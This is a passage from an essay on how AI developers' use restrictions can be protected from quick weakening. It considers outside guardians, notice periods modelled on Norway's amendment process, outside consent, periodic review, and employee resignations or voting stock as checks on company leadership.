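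Outside guardians have a poor record too, though there are too few cases to prove much. Fortune, describing a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the ice cream maker's independent board kept authority over its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli settlements. Unilever left the board in place but got around it by selling the Israeli business to a local manufacturer over the board's objections, and years of lawsuits followed.

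### Slowing a change down

A rule can be hard to weaken quickly without being permanent. In Norway, the Storting must receive a proposed constitutional amendment before an election and can pass it only after the election, by a two-thirds majority, which gives voters a chance to object. An AI developer could adopt a much more modest delay, such as publishing any weaker use restriction 90 days before it takes effect. Staff, customers and journalists could then argue about the change before the company signed a contract that depended on it.

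Such a delay might even have helped Anthropic in February 2026, when the US defence secretary gave it three days to drop its limits on Claude. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. If Anthropic's charter had required 90 days' notice, Amodei could truthfully have said that he had no power to agree by the deadline. The Pentagon might still have punished the company, or waited out the notice period.

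Outside consent works best if the outsider loses nothing by refusing. The attorneys general met this condition, whereas the World Bank wanted its showcase project to succeed. A developer could be required to get consent only for loosening a restriction, so that it could still tighten one quickly in response to a new danger. People may disagree about which changes loosen a rule, but exempting a particular customer always loosens it.

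An automatic review deals with Jefferson's worry. Someone outside the company would have to report every five years, say, on whether a rule still makes sense, and the rule would stay in force unless the company openly changed it. A suspension of a rule, by contrast, should end after a few months unless those in charge publicly renew it. Governments in a crisis, like Ireland's in 2009, could then act quickly without making the emergency rules permanent by default.

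### Resignations as a check

Employees can object without a clause in a charter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called its culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the leading developers.

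These warnings drew much attention, and they are useful because insiders know things that regulators don't. Insiders also give something up by speaking out, which makes their warnings more believable than a press release. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and could take back shares they had already earned if they refused.

But a company with thousands of employees can replace one researcher. OpenAI's staff forced a reversal in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. They wanted their chief executive back, and their own share sale was at stake. Nothing suggests they would do the same over a use restriction. Resignations may even weaken the check they are meant to provide. If the most worried tenth of a safety team leaves, the remaining members are on average less worried, and the next person to object has fewer allies. Bengio's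 advice would therefore work best if most safety staff followed it together, and could do harm if only a few did.

According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic plans to give employees other than the co-founders a formal say through a special class of stock that has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need these votes to overrule the trust, an employee who disagrees with the founders can do more by staying and voting no than by resigning. But many employees also own ordinary shares, which may make them reluctant to side with trustees who want to slow the company down.
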